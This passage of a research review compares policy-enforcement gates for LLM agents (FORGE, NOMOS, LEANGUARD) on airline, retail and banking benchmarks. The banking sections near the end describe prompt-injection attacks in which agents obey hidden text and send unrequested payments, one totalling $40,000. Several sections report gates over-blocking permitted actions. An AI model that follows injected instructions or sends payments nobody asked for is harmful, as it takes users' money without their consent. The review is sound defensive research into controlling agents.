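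Palumbo and colleagues built a system called FORGE to enforce such rules. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, note that it first circulated as PCAS, the name under which some other work may cite it. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving conclusions from a set of facts. In simplified form, the cancellation rule is:

eligible(r) = booked within 24 hours, or cancelled by the airline, or business class, or (insured and reason covered)

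deny cancel(r) if the agent has looked up r and eligible(r) is false

Suppose a passenger booked an economy ticket three days ago and bought insurance. Her flight is on schedule and she hasn't flown any part of the trip.

| Condition | Where the fact comes from | She says her plans changed | She says she is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked within 24 hours | Reservation | False | False |
| Cancelled by the airline | Flight status | False | False |
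| Business class | Reservation | False | False |
| Insured, and reason covered | Reservation and her message | False | True |
| Decision on the cancellation | | Deny | Allow |

When the agent requests the cancellation, FORGE pauses the call and evaluates the rules. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so if none of the four conditions holds, the reservation is ineligible. FORGE then denies the call and returns the reason to the agent, which can explain it to the customer or try something else. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server.

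NOMOS, a compiler built at the company Corners, turns the same policy sentence into a prohibition on the cancellation tool. The sentence lists the grounds on which cancellation is permitted, and the compiler inverts it so that the gate blocks the call unless at least one of them holds.

The systems behave differently when the agent hasn't looked up the reservation. FORGE has another rule that requires a lookup first. In NOMOS, a prohibition lets the call through if the facts it needs are missing. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats missing data as an error and denies the call.

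### Who writes the rules, and what is proved

| | FORGE | NOMOS | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | A person or a language model, with validation before use | A language model, using conditions that a person has programmed | An automated tool drafts them and people correct them |
| Guarantee | A call that the rules deny never runs, if FORGE intercepts every relevant call and has the right facts | No formal proof, but code checks that each rule can work | A machine-checked proof that the gate applies the rules according to their formal meaning |
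| Language model inside the check | Optional | None | None |

LEANGUARD's rules are in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A permit allows a kind of action, a requirement adds a condition, and a prohibition rules an action out. The decision is:

allow ⇔ at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and no rule produces an error

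The rules can refer to earlier events. For example, a rule can require the agent to read an order before changing it. LEANGUARD also records each call before sending it, so an agent can't repeat a single-use action while the result of its first attempt is unknown.

The proof covers every possible history of calls. It shows that the gate follows the Lean rules, but not that those rules match what the airline meant. Two of the Lean rules are deliberately stricter than the benchmark's policy.

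A language model could instead read the conversation and judge each write. Yu and colleagues built such a verifier, modelled on the existing PolicyGuard system, and tested it on the airline tasks. Its task success rate didn't differ significantly from NOMOS's, but the average run took 74% longer. When a smaller local model did the checking, the chance of passing a task five times in a row fell to 16%, compared with 32% for NOMOS.

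The three compilers also differ in what counts as confirmation. FORGE's airline rules accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, which is looser than Concordat's test. In NOMOS, each write uses up a confirmation, even if the write fails. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting error and the agent tried again. NOMOS blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to one specific change and to the current version of the records.

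### Rules that lock the agent out

A translated rule can be impossible to satisfy. The shop's policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before doing anything else. When a language model translated this sentence for NOMOS, it sometimes produced a rule that blocked every tool until verification, including the two lookup tools needed to verify the customer, so the agent could never use any of its tools.

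Yu and colleagues wrote automatic checks for such errors. If a condition would block the only tools that can satisfy it, the compiler unblocks those tools. It also rejects any rule that needs an argument its tool doesn't have, and limits the confirmation rule to tools that write to the database. These checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. After the compiler merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

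The checks cover one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other. Concordat's test is broader and rejects any protocol with a state from which the agent can't reach an end state.

A rule can also run as written but misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule on runs recorded without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that passed.

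### Fewer violations, and fewer writes

FORGE's tests used three large models from different companies, NOMOS used the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and LEANGUARD used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives results on τ²-bench, with success measured on a single try.

| System | Tasks | Forbidden writes, without and with the gate | Success without gate | Success with gate |
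|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Airline | – | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE | Retail | – | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| NOMOS | Airline | 66.3% and 2.6% of writes | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS | Retail | 30.8% and 6.9% of writes | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| LEANGUARD | Airline, retail and telephone | At least 33 and 0 calls | 72.7% | 70.9% |

LEANGUARD's result of zero violations has the same limitation as Concordat's, because the rules that block the calls also define the violations. A language model separately checked the agents' actions against the full written policy and found violations in 9.7% of runs without the gate and 6.5% of runs with it. This judge can make mistakes, but some of the remaining violations probably concern requirements that the Lean rules leave out.

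Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The results still depend on those rules. After an audit, they added two missing rules for the shop, and its measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The rates also depend on whether one confirmation can cover several changes the agent announced together. If it can, the rates without a gate fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop.

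FORGE denied 246 calls in 1,968 runs. The improvement came from the airline tasks on which it denied at least one call. Average success on those tasks rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while success on tasks with no denials stayed at 84.8%. Yu and colleagues cite a larger gain for FORGE, from 58% to 98%, but that was on six selected tasks.

A gate can also raise the success rate by stopping an agent from changing anything. When Yu and colleagues tested another model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the airline tasks, the gate raised success from 22.8% to 46.8%. With the gate, the agent passed 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 writes in total, so it passed at least 89 runs without changing the database. Many airline tasks evidently require no change, as in the original τ-bench. The gate clearly protected the database, but these scores give little evidence that it helped the agent complete permitted changes.

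The shop results are more informative on this point because the Gemma agent made almost as many writes with the gate as without it. Its success rate barely changed. The share of runs that passed without any violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, but the rise is less than one percentage point if a single "yes" counts as approval for several changes.

### Permitted changes that the gate blocks

One sentence of the airline's policy forbids modifying basic economy flights, but another lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. Both changes use the same tool. NOMOS attached the first sentence to that tool, so it also blocked upgrades.

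Yu and colleagues examined 43 airline refusals that NOMOS would have made in runs that passed without it, and found four that were wrong in this way. An earlier comparison had missed the error and counted all of NOMOS's airline refusals as correct, because the independent rules they had written by hand contained the same mistake.

LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, and 164 of them broke no rules except the two that were stricter than the policy. Agents succeeded on 68.9% of tasks when LEANGUARD reported only that a call had not run, and on 70.9% when it also reported the failed rule and a hint. Without a gate, they succeeded on 72.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference from 70.9%.

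Sankar and colleagues also tested a search that adjusts a denied call until the rules allow it. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the search could reduce a proposed payment from 70 units to 40. It found an allowed version for 88 of 252 denials caused by argument values, but agents don't use the search yet. For a booking or a refund, the customer would have to agree to the new amount.

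Very strict rules can reduce success on ordinary tasks much more. In a separate security test called DTap, Sankar and colleagues gave LEANGUARD's agents permission to read but not to write. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In a simulated Slack workspace, NOMOS allowed agents to message or fetch only targets that the user had named. It stopped every attack, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because many of them require a channel or link that the agent finds by reading.

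### What a gate can guarantee in principle

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a gate can enforce perfectly. Such a gate never lets a violation through and never interferes with a run that follows the policy. Ray proves that a gate can do this only if the policy meets two conditions:

1. Every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can make the run acceptable again.
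2. The gate can tell, from the history and the facts available to it, whether the next action would reach that point.

The confirmation rule meets the first condition, because an unconfirmed write violates it immediately. A daily limit on transfers to one person meets both if the gate keeps a running total. In a shared database, every agent's gate would have to use the same total, as with the restaurant's limit of 40 guests.

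A rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment fails the first condition. When the agent requests the payment, the gate can't determine whether the confirmation will come. Allowing the payment risks a violation, while blocking it would interfere with a run that might have followed the rule. A system could enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, much as Atomix holds back emails. A gate also can't enforce a rule that the airline must eventually pay every valid refund, because it can't make an agent act.

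### Conditions that need judgement

Some rules depend on questions that code can't settle by comparing two fields. For example, if an insured passenger wants to cancel because her aunt is in hospital, whether her policy covers this may depend on how someone interprets its wording.

FORGE can send such questions to a language model. Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal assistant that told a manager when an employee was free. The assistant's first draft mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. The model inside the check classified these as private reasons, and FORGE blocked the reply until the assistant gave only times. The researchers acknowledge that the model could miss a reason that was worded differently.

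Models can also misjudge plain facts. When Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review their hand-written rules, it wrongly treated four bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour rule. Such comparisons are therefore better left to code, with a model used only for what remains.

If a judge makes mistakes, the operator has to trade missed violations against wrongly blocked customers. Suppose a model sorts cancellation reasons into three groups, with these results:

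| Model's verdict | Reasons that are not covered | Reasons that are covered |
|---|---|---|
| Not covered | 80% | 5% |
| Unclear | 15% | 15% |
| Covered | 5% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only the first group, it misses 20% of forbidden cancellations and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted ones. If it also blocks unclear cases, it misses 5% and wrongly blocks 20%. To miss none, it would have to block every cancellation. Ray proves that no other rule using the same information can improve on the best available trade-off, even if it adds more code or combines several verdicts. Better information, such as a doctor's letter, could improve the trade-off.

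This result assumes that a refusal doesn't change later requests. In a conversation it often does, because the agent may try another tool or the customer may change their account. Ray shows that tests on fixed examples, or on runs without a gate, may therefore fail to predict how a gate will perform in use. NOMOS's replays have the same limitation, because the recorded agent continues as if nothing had blocked it.

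### Facts that are old, missing or false

FORGE and NOMOS take their facts about reservations from the agent's earlier lookups. If another program changes a record after the lookup, the gate may approve a cancellation that the rules now forbid. LEANGUARD instead reads the current records when the agent requests the call, which leaves less time for a record to change before the write but doesn't prevent it.

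A gate must also check the right record. If a lookup returns a different customer named Sophia Silva, the gate checks that customer's reservation and may allow the agent to cancel it.

In the Instagram attacks, Meta's records already contained the fact needed for the check. But when a passenger cancels because of illness, the airline's records may show that she has insurance but not that she is ill. FORGE and NOMOS take the reason from what she writes, so a healthy passenger with insurance can get a refund by claiming to be ill. The gate would still stop a passenger who falsely claimed to have insurance. To stop the healthy passenger, the airline would have to ask for evidence of illness and have someone check it before giving the refund.

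### Permitted calls that serve an attacker

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on simulated banking tasks in which an attacker hid text in files or records to try to redirect the agent. The rules allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or who already appeared in the account's history. Agents tried to use the attacker's account or password in 183 of 432 runs, and the gate blocked every such call.

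In 8 of 288 runs under the standard attack, the agent instead sent an injected payment to someone already in the account's history. The rules allowed this because they checked the recipient but not whether the user had asked for the payment. With Llama 3.3 70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totalled $41,250. The agent sent $40,000 of that in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

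A stricter rule could require each payment to match a user's request, but Yu and colleagues haven't tested one. It would also need a way to recognise such requests, including those that don't give a name or an amount, such as a request to pay "the same as last month".
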